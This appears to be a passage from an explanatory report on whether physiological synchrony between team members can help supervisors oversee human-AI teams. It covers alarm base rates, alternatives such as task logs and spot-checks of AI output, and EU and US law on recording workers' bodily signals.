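The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common failure is. The following example uses the 73% accuracy that Sharika and colleagues obtained with heart rate in laboratory groups. It assumes, for illustration, that an alarm goes off in 73% of failing sessions (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 73% of the others (its specificity). Nobody has shown that a synchrony alarm reaches these figures at work or in a human-AI team.

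If *f* is the share of sessions that fail:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × f) / [sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)]

Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions are failing. The alarm catches about 37 of them and misses 13. It also goes off in 27% of the other 950, or about 257 sessions, so about one alarm in eight comes from a failing session.

| Failing sessions per 1,000 | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
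|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 13 | 257 | 12% |
| 200 | 146 | 54 | 216 | 40% |
| 480 | 350 | 130 | 140 | 71% |

The bottom row is close to the laboratory experiment, in which about 48% of the groups chose the wrong candidate. The alarm is equally accurate in every row. It looks much better in the laboratory because the researchers designed a task that half the groups would fail, and most organisations would not keep running a team that failed that often.

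A supervisor who gets seven false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore the alarms. If 5% of sessions fail, specificity would have to rise from 73% to about 96%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half of the alarms to be right.

The same score could be useful for choosing which recordings to review. An instructor with time for 294 recordings would find about 15 failing sessions by choosing at random and 37 by choosing those with an alarm. Reviewing the other 257 recordings with alarms would take some time, but it wouldn't interrupt a team.

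For live use, 73% is probably optimistic. The classifier used data from whole discussions, whereas a live alarm would need a new result every few minutes. With five independent checks per session, each with a 27% chance of a false alarm, the alarm would go off at least once in 79% of the sessions where nothing is wrong. Checks of the same team would not be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 27%.

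Pooled results also point to a weaker alarm. Nemmi and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.26 between physiological synchrony and group performance from the 2021 meta-analysis by Mayo, Lavidor and Gordon. If both are normally distributed and the worst 5% of sessions count as failures, 1,000 sessions would include 50 failures. An alarm that went off for the less synchronised half would catch about 35 of them, so about one alarm in 14 would be right. Choosing 500 sessions at random would catch about 25. The estimate also assumes that low synchrony is always a sign of poor performance, which several experiments contradict.

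### Problems that better sensors would not solve

More accurate recordings would reduce the false alarms, but not the risk that a team is synchronized while following a wrong AI. Two people who trust an AI completely will read its messages at the same moments, act on them together and seldom argue. This could keep their synchrony high or steady whether the AI is right or wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If two operators begin to doubt a faulty AI and only one stops to check its advice, their synchrony may even fall and set off a low-synchrony alarm just as the team starts to work properly.

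Crowell and colleagues warn about excessive trust, but they did not put the soldiers they studied in situations designed to produce it. They propose experiments that would do this as a next step. Until researchers run such experiments and measure synchrony in them, there is no direct evidence on whether a supervisor could use synchrony to tell justified agreement from shared deference.

Automation also tends to reduce the number of people whose synchrony can be measured. Crowell and colleagues mention smaller crews as one reason the military might want autonomous systems. At the extreme, one person directing many agents has no human partner to synchronise with. Comparing that person with an operator who directs a different set of agents would not help much, because the two are doing separate work and any similarity might show only that they started their shifts at the same time. Yet a lone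 operator may need more oversight, because no colleague is there to notice a mistake.

A score that affects people's jobs may change how they behave. If strangers in the feedback trials can learn to raise their synchrony by trying, employees whose bonus or next shift depends on it can too. Breathing in step is one likely method. *Interpersonal neural synchrony and mental disorders*, a review, reports that among 21 pairs who meditated in virtual reality, adding feedback on matched breathing made partners' EEG more alike than brain feedback alone did.

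Teams could also change how they work to raise their score. A commander and a safety officer might stay in the same room when they should split up, or avoid an argument they needed to have. Earlier experiments found the link between synchrony and performance in people who had no reason to raise their scores, and the link might disappear if people had a reason to do so.

Even without a bonus, sharing the signals can become a burden. *Shared User Interfaces of Physiological Data* (2022), a review of systems that show people each other's bodily signals, warns that these systems can create "unwanted pressure to constantly share biofeedback" and make users feel unduly responsible for others' wellbeing. An organisation could limit these effects by using the score only for training, but then it could not use it to supervise anyone.

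### Task logs, messages and direct checks

Many teams already produce data that could offer an alternative to a synchrony alarm. Supervisors can use task logs to see how often people override an AI, how long they take to accept its advice, and whether they open the evidence behind it. If someone approves a two-page plan after three seconds, a supervisor has good reason to ask whether they read it.

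Logs can also be misleading. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. One team rejects the ten wrong ones, while another rejects ten at random and catches one mistake on average. Both teams accept 90% of the recommendations, so a supervisor can tell them apart only by finding out which ones were wrong.

One advantage of communication patterns is that they exist even when a team has only one person. Demir, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration of the Impact of Interpersonal Communication and Coordination Dynamics on Team Effectiveness*, studied 60 people who each worked with a robot to search a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. A trained researcher secretly controlled the robot and sent scripted messages. The participant watched the robot's video feed, exchanged text messages with it, and marked victims and structural changes on a map. Each pair completed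 two 20-minute missions. Depending on the condition, the robot always explained its changes of plan, explained them only when asked, or never explained them.

The researchers coded each message only by its sender, 1 for the participant and 0 for the robot, then applied recurrence analysis to the sequence. Pairs with a higher recurrence rate found and correctly classified more victims but marked the changes to the building less accurately. Pairs with longer repeated sequences found fewer victims.

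The recurrence rate is simpler than it sounds. With only two symbols, any two messages from the same sender count as a recurrence, so the rate depends only on how many messages each one sent:

recurrence rate = p² + (1 − p)²

Here *p* is the participant's share of the messages, and the formula compares each message with every message, including itself. The rate is 50% if each side sends half the messages and 62.5% if the robot sends three-quarters, whatever order they come in. This may explain why the rate was highest when the robot always explained itself. A supervisor could get the same information by counting each side's messages, although Demir and colleagues interpret the rate as a tendency to return to the same communication pattern. The length of repeated sequences does depend on the order of the messages.

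The relationships were weak. The statistical models explained about 9% of the variation in how accurately people marked the building and 5% of the variation in victims found. The models also treated each person's two missions as independent. As with synchrony, the same score could be a good or a bad sign, depending on which part of the job mattered. Message counts are therefore no more proven as an alarm than synchrony. But they cost almost nothing to collect, work with a single operator, and come with a written record the supervisor can read.

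The content of speech may add information. In the Army simulator, soldiers used fewer adjectives when they trusted the automation more (−0.22), perhaps because they relied on its displays to describe the scene. Soldiers whose use of small words such as "the" and "we" was more like their teammates' also reported more cooperation (0.22). Pupil synchrony correlated with cooperation ratings at 0.15. The two analyses differ too much for an exact comparison, but they give no reason to think that a supervisor would have learned more from eye-tracking glasses than from the microphones.

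Speech measures fail in some settings. In the gunnery study by Schaefer and colleagues, the commander did most of the talking, so the researchers decided against measuring shared vocabulary and turn-taking. Nemmi and colleagues note that live speech analysis needs a microphone for each person and a lot of computing power. Video can measure movement without worn sensors, but the usual method works best when people stay fairly still.

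Checking the AI's output is the only one of these methods that directly tests whether the AI is wrong. If 10% of its recommendations are wrong, a supervisor who checks 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one error, provided they can recognise it. Errors are easy to recognise in a calculation but hard to recognise in a route through a burning building, where the right answer may become clear only later. In training, an instructor can insert known errors and count how many the team catches, which tests the people as well as the AI.

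| Source of information | Works with one person and an AI | What it can show if the AI is wrong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological synchrony | No | Nothing directly; people may be in step because they all believe it | High and low scores are both ambiguous |
| Task logs | Yes | Whether people accepted or checked the wrong advice | Acceptance is appropriate when the AI is right |
| Communication patterns | Yes | Whether anyone asked questions or objected | Little to measure when people work silently |
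| Checks of the AI's output | Yes | The error itself | Slow or impossible when nobody knows the right answer |

### Where synchrony might still help

The case for using synchrony is strongest when simpler signals are scarce or unavailable. A team may work in silence, as divers or soldiers near an enemy sometimes do, or produce few log entries because its work is manual. Its supervisor may also be too far away to watch.

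Nemmi and colleagues propose measuring synchrony in space crews, where several of these conditions apply. Crews tend to talk to mission control less as a mission goes on, so a synchrony index might help controllers detect a conflict that nobody has reported. On a long mission, controllers could also compare a crew with its own earlier recordings, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different teams.

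But Nemmi and colleagues also cite a review of simulated missions that weakens this case. It found a clear link between cohesion and performance in teams that lived together for short periods in ordinary conditions, but a less clear one in teams that spent longer together in isolation. Even an index that tracked cohesion perfectly might therefore predict performance least well in the crews it is meant for. As of their 2025 article, the researchers had a plan for validating the index but no results.

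Remote work on Earth is a more common case, although it usually leaves plenty of messages and logs. Physiological similarity may also be a poor guide to how well remote teams are working. In the study by Streuber and colleagues, members of virtual-reality groups were about as physiologically alike as members of face-to-face groups, yet the virtual-reality groups produced the fewest ideas. Synchrony is less useful for fast work than it might seem, because only EEG is quick enough to follow a rapid exchange, and movement disrupts EEG more than the other measures.

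To show that synchrony adds anything, researchers would first have to fix one index and one threshold, then test them on new teams. They should predict failures from logs and communication alone, then again with synchrony included. The size of the improvement matters more than the accuracy of synchrony alone. In the earlier example, suppose a log-based alarm is also 73% sensitive and 73% specific, and the supervisor acts only when both alarms go off. If their errors are unrelated, the pair would catch about 27 of the 50 failures with 69 false alarms, so 28% of the joint alarms would be right, up from 12% for either alarm alone. If both alarms respond to how much people are talking, the second would add almost nothing.

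Even if synchrony improved prediction, it would take a randomised trial to show that it helps supervisors make better decisions. Teams of at least two people would work with a real AI that gives wrong advice at times the researchers chose in advance. All supervisors would see the logs and messages. A third would also see the team's synchrony, and another third would see a sham display replayed from a different team. The researchers would count how many failures each group of supervisors caught, how quickly, and how often they interrupted a team that was doing well. Some of the planted errors should be ones the whole team is likely to believe, since a synchrony display could falsely reassure supervisors in those cases.

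Such a trial would need to be much larger than most studies of synchrony. If supervisors catch 60% of failures with the sham display and 75% with the real one, researchers would need about 150 failing sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting errors would make this feasible, because waiting for failures that occur in 5% of sessions would require about 3,000 sessions per group.

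## Privacy, consent and the law on recording workers' bodies

Even the trial described above would need people to wear sensors while they work. An employer who wants to record workers routinely must consider what else the recordings contain, whether employees are free to refuse, and what the law allows. In the European Union, the law's limits depend more on what the employer wants to infer from the sensor than on the sensor itself.

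### What the recordings reveal

A synchrony score is a single number, but it is calculated from recordings that can contain information about a worker's health. Doctors use electrical recordings of the heart to find irregular rhythms, and EEG to investigate epilepsy. Heart rate also changes with fever, pregnancy, lack of sleep and some common medicines. Wristbands and eight-electrode headsets record less than hospital equipment, so an employer could not reliably diagnose anyone with them. But an employer could still guess at a worker's health, and the worker could lose work whether or not the guess was right.

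The recordings may also identify the worker they came from. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list heartbeats, EEG and electrocardiograms, along with gait and voice, as characteristics that can yield biometric data. Removing workers' names may therefore not make the files anonymous.

Low synchrony might point to a medical condition. *Reduced nonverbal interpersonal synchrony in autism spectrum disorder independent of partner diagnosis* and *Reduced interpersonal head synchrony in youth at clinical high risk for psychosis* both report less synchrony of movement in the groups they studied. If physiological signals follow the same pattern, a supervisor who treats low synchrony as bad teamwork could penalise a team for including an autistic person.

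Reporting only a team score does not avoid these problems, because every method of calculating synchrony starts from each person's own signal. A supervisor can also sometimes work out who was out of step from team scores alone. Suppose three people have an average synchrony of 0.5 across their three pairs. One of them takes a break, and the score for the remaining pair is 0.9. If that pair's synchrony has not changed, the two pairs that included the absent person must have averaged 0.3, so the supervisor can tell that this person was out of step with the others. In a human-AI team with only two people, the team score is the score for that one pair.

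### Consent and health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of health data, which it defines as personal data that reveal something about someone's physical or mental health. An employer needs a specific ground to use health data, such as explicit consent, a duty under employment law, or occupational medicine. Heart rate readings may not count as health data in every setting, but the case that they do is stronger when an employer uses them to look for stress or exhaustion.

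The GDPR and the AI Act define biometric data differently. Under the GDPR, the data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The European Commission explains that the AI Act dropped this condition so that it would also cover systems that use biometric data for purposes other than identification. Heartbeat recordings that an employer doesn't use to identify anyone may therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

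Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely and can withdraw it. This is difficult at work, where a safety officer who refuses a headset may reasonably worry about being left off the next team. Recital 44 of the AI Act, which DATUREX reproduces, gives the "imbalance of power" at work and the intrusiveness of emotion recognition as reasons for restricting the technology. An employer would therefore usually need a legal ground other than consent, and the grounds for using health data do not include a general wish to improve teamwork.

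The synchrony experiments can't show how employees would respond to such monitoring. Most participants were volunteers, many of them students, and their scores did not affect their jobs. People who agree to wear a headset for a researcher for an hour might not agree to wear one for a manager every week. Researchers could offer employees the same sensors but randomly vary the conditions, for example whether only the team sees the score or its manager does too. They could then compare how many employees refused, how stressed those who accepted felt, and how openly they spoke to one another.

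### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f), as Prighter reproduces it, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except "for medical or safety reasons". According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission interprets the ban as also covering intentions, and the workplace as any setting where someone works. The ban could therefore apply to systems used on rescue teams, hospital staff and medical students in a simulator.

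Some synchrony systems may fall outside the Act. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes or developed solely for scientific research, and its recitals also exclude software that only follows rules written by people. A program that correlates two heart rates and sounds an alarm when the correlation drops below a fixed value might qualify, but the classifier that Sharika and colleagues trained on group discussions probably would not. The heart-rate program would still have to comply with the GDPR.

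The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, approved in February 2025, are the main guide to how the ban works. They are not binding (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains on its page *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

The ban refers to the emotions of "a natural person", but two examples from the European Commission suggest that a company could not escape it just by averaging people's signals into a measure of the team's synchrony. Neither example concerns synchrony itself. The first, in the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, is cameras that judge the mood of a concert audience so that organisers can send security staff to an aggressive section. The Commission treats this as emotion recognition because the system has to screen individual people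 to assess the crowd. The second, in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, is the separate ban on predicting crime from personality or profiling, which applies whether a system assesses one person or a group because it protects every individual assessed.

### Cohesion, trust, workload and fatigue

The same calculation could appear on a supervisor's screen under several names. The legal definition depends on what the system is for, so the name alone should not settle the calculation's legal status.

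"Cohesion" can mean how united people feel or how well they coordinate their actions. The first meaning is close to an emotion. The European Commission says "emotions" should be read broadly and warns that calling anger an "angry attitude" does not avoid the rules. A company that tested its cohesion score against members' ratings of how close they felt would find it hard to argue that the score measures only coordination. It would have a stronger case if it had tested the score against the timing of their actions.

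"Trust" is probably riskier because it involves an attitude towards a person or machine, and often an intention to rely on them. A system that predicts from brain activity that an operator is about to reject an AI's advice could count as inferring an intention, even if its score is called "AI reliance".

Mental workload is harder to classify. The Act's recitals list happiness, sadness, anger and shame among the emotions, and pain and fatigue among the physical states that are not emotions, but workload is on neither list. A company could argue that being busy is not a feeling, but that argument would be weaker if the system also reported stress or frustration. The EEG system that Ronca and colleagues used in operating theatres estimated emotional engagement as well as workload, so an employer could not describe the combined score as a measure of workload alone.

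Fatigue detection has the clearest exemption from the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of detecting tiredness in professional pilots to prevent accidents. However, the system would have to measure fatigue, and two people can be closely synchronised whether they are exhausted or alert. An employer trying to prevent accidents caused by tiredness would do better to measure each person's alertness directly than to compare their heart rates.

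Whether an employer may use the other three labels depends largely on the exception for medical and safety reasons. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the Commission wants this exception read narrowly, so that it does not cover general wellbeing. A system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited. A warning that two rescuers in a gas-filled building are panicking has a direct safety purpose, but a score that an employer uses in every meeting, on the theory that cohesive teams have fewer accidents, probably does not.

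The ban is also a reason to prefer some simpler signals. CMS lists inferring emotions from written text as outside the ban, because text is not biometric data. A supervisor could therefore infer anger from a team's typed messages without breaching this rule, but not from their voices. The GDPR would still apply to the messages.

### When monitoring is allowed but high-risk

The AI Act allows uses it classifies as high-risk if the provider and the employer meet certain requirements, but another law may still prohibit those uses. Two high-risk categories are relevant here.

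The first is emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover, including systems used at work for medical or safety reasons. The second is AI for monitoring or evaluating workers' performance or behaviour. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts "patterns of interaction with colleagues" as behaviour, which is a fairly good description of what a synchrony score is meant to measure. According to a footnote, systems that measure brain waves, heart rate or fatigue may be high-risk when employers use them to monitor or evaluate performance, but not when the purpose is purely medical or safety-related.

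A fatigue alarm used only for safety would fall outside both high-risk categories. An alarm that inferred fear for the same purpose would not be banned or count as worker monitoring, but it would still be high-risk because it recognises emotion.

Who sees the result also affects whether a system counts as high-risk worker monitoring, but not whether it counts as emotion recognition. A system that supports workers in their tasks without pressing them to produce more is not high-risk worker monitoring if it alerts only the worker. But the Commission treats a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood as emotion recognition even if nobody else sees the result. So an employer can't assume that giving the score only to the team makes emotion recognition acceptable.

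A similar distinction applies to training. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system is not high-risk if it tracks employees' progress in voluntary courses and gives feedback only to them. It becomes high-risk if the assessment affects promotion or continued employment. An instructor who uses synchrony to choose which moments to discuss in a debriefing would need to keep the scores out of staff files.

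A system is still high-risk if a manager formally makes the decision but relies heavily on its output. Splitting the software into parts does not change the classification, because the Commission assesses components that work towards the same purpose as one system. An AI teammate that moved tasks between people in response to their bodily signals might also fall under another high-risk use, allocating work by individual behaviour or traits. It is unclear whether a few minutes of high workload would count as such a trait.

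### What human oversight requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, which might seem to give employers a reason to monitor teams that work with AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the amended text, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

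All but the last of these concern the AI. The last, automation bias, concerns people, but synchrony can't distinguish a team that rightly trusts an AI from one that wrongly trusts it. The article doesn't require employers to record the bodies of people who work with the AI. Checking the AI's output and practising how to override it are more direct ways to meet the requirement.

A high-risk synchrony system would need human oversight under Article 14. Its provider would have to enable a supervisor to interpret the score correctly and know when to ignore it. This would be difficult with a score that peaked both when medical residents made discoveries and when they were stuck. The supervisor could also come to trust the synchrony alarm too much, which is known as automation bias, and interrupt a team that was working well because its score was low.

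### Which rules apply in late 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the ban on inferring emotions at work.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
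| Duty to tell people that permitted emotion recognition is in use | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk emotion recognition and worker monitoring, including Article 14 | From 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| The same requirements for systems already in use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly after that date. A private company could therefore install a permitted synchrony system in 2027 and use it for years without meeting the requirements. This grace period does not apply to banned systems.

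*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that whoever uses an emotion recognition system must tell people about it. A notice on the wall could satisfy part of this duty without asking workers for consent or giving them a way to refuse.

There has been little enforcement to clarify the difficult cases. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that none had announced any action a year after the bans took effect. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for high-risk systems in mid-2026 and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, promised a final version by the end of the year.

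### Neural data in the United States and UNESCO's recommendation

In 2024, the US states of Colorado and California both added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws cover. Colorado's law generally excludes people acting as employees, while California's covers employees of businesses large enough to fall under it and gives them some power to limit how the business uses their sensitive information.

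California defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. EEG data clearly fits this definition. Skin conductance is less clear, because the nervous system controls sweating but the sensor measures the skin. fNIRS is similarly unclear, because it measures blood oxygen. Two companies selling similar "team synchrony" scores could therefore have different legal duties because they use different sensors.

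UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It is not binding, so workers could not rely on it in court unless their country wrote it into law. But it gives governments a common starting point.

### Is the intrusion proportionate?

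The case for monitoring is strongest where a mistake can kill someone. A tired pilot or overwhelmed rescuer may not notice the problem or want to admit it, and passengers and victims have not agreed to that risk. People who work in dangerous places may also want a colleague outside to know when their bodies are under strain. These reasons support measuring danger signs in individuals, such as overheating or falling asleep, much more than they support measuring whether two people's signals resemble each other.

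One objection to recording workers' bodies is that people have little control over their sweat or heartbeat, unlike what they write in a message, so they cannot keep a reaction private while they decide what to do about it. An employee who disagrees with a manager might appear agitated on a screen before speaking. Employers may also find new uses for the data, such as using a recording made for training as evidence in a dispute about sick leave or dismissal.

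An intrusion is proportionate only if it serves a legitimate purpose, helps to achieve it, goes no further than necessary, and its harm to people does not exceed its benefits. Weak validity makes several of these conditions harder to meet. If a score does not reliably show that a team is failing, recording people does little to prevent failures. If task logs provide the same information, the recording is unnecessary.

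The benefit of measuring synchrony therefore depends on how much it adds to the logs. In the previous section's example of two equally accurate alarms with unrelated errors, the log-based alarm alone would catch about 37 of the 50 failures in 1,000 sessions. If the supervisor also responded to the synchrony alarm, the total would rise to about 46, but there would be about 187 more false alarms. With two people per team, the employer would have to make 2,000 recordings to catch about ten more failures. That might be worthwhile if each failure would kill someone and a supervisor could still prevent it, but not if each one meant a slightly worse presentation. The gain would be smaller if the two alarms tended to miss the same failures.

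The recordings contain the same information about health whether or not the synchrony score means anything, although an inaccurate score may reveal less about the team. The legal definition of emotion recognition also depends on a system's purpose, so the ban still covers a system sold to detect trust even if it does so badly. Stronger evidence that a score tracks trust or closeness would make it more clearly emotion recognition.

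In its draft guidelines, the Commission criticises emotion recognition for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Synchrony measures raise similar concerns. Researchers have seldom recorded the same team twice in the same condition, the same peak in synchrony can accompany opposite states, and a threshold from one task may fail in another. An employer would need evidence on reliability, specificity and generalisability from its own kind of work before it could make a good case that the recording is proportionate.

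### Safeguards

Processing the signals on the device would reduce the risk of leaks, but this is harder for synchrony than for a fitness tracker because a program has to compare signals from different people. The wristbands could send a simplified signal, such as one heart rate value every two seconds, to a small computer that the team carries. That computer would calculate the synchrony score and delete the values, so the employer would never receive the recordings.

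Deleting raw recordings also makes errors harder to find. In the Army gunnery study, the researchers could correct the wristbands' faulty heart rates only because they had kept the raw signal. An employer could first test the equipment on paid volunteers who agree to longer storage, then delete data promptly in ordinary use.

If the team owned the score, its members would see it first and decide whether to show it to anyone else. This would suit training, where they might use the score to find a moment worth discussing, but not an alarm for an outside supervisor, who has to see the score immediately. Individuals would still be exposed to their colleagues, particularly in a pair, where each person knows their own reactions and can guess at the other's. Each member should therefore be able to delete a session without the others' agreement.

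A rule against using synchrony scores in appraisal has to cover indirect uses too. If a manager sees the scores and later decides who gets promoted, it is hard to verify that the scores didn't influence the decision. Keeping the scores from managers altogether is safer and would also give teams less reason to manipulate the scores.

The right to refuse is probably the hardest safeguard to provide, because a whole-team score needs data from everyone. If each person has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, about 34% of four-person teams and 57% of eight-person teams will include at least one refusal. When one refusal switches off the system for everyone, colleagues and managers may pressure the person who refused.

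An occupational health service could ask each worker privately for consent and tell the employer only whether it may record the team. The service could also leave some willing teams unrecorded at random, so that a missing score would not prove that someone had refused. In a pair, this would keep the person who agreed from knowing the other's answer for certain. The employer would still need to supervise the unrecorded teams through logs, conversation and checks of the AI's work. If those methods are good enough to keep the unrecorded teams safe, the employer has to explain why the other teams need sensors.
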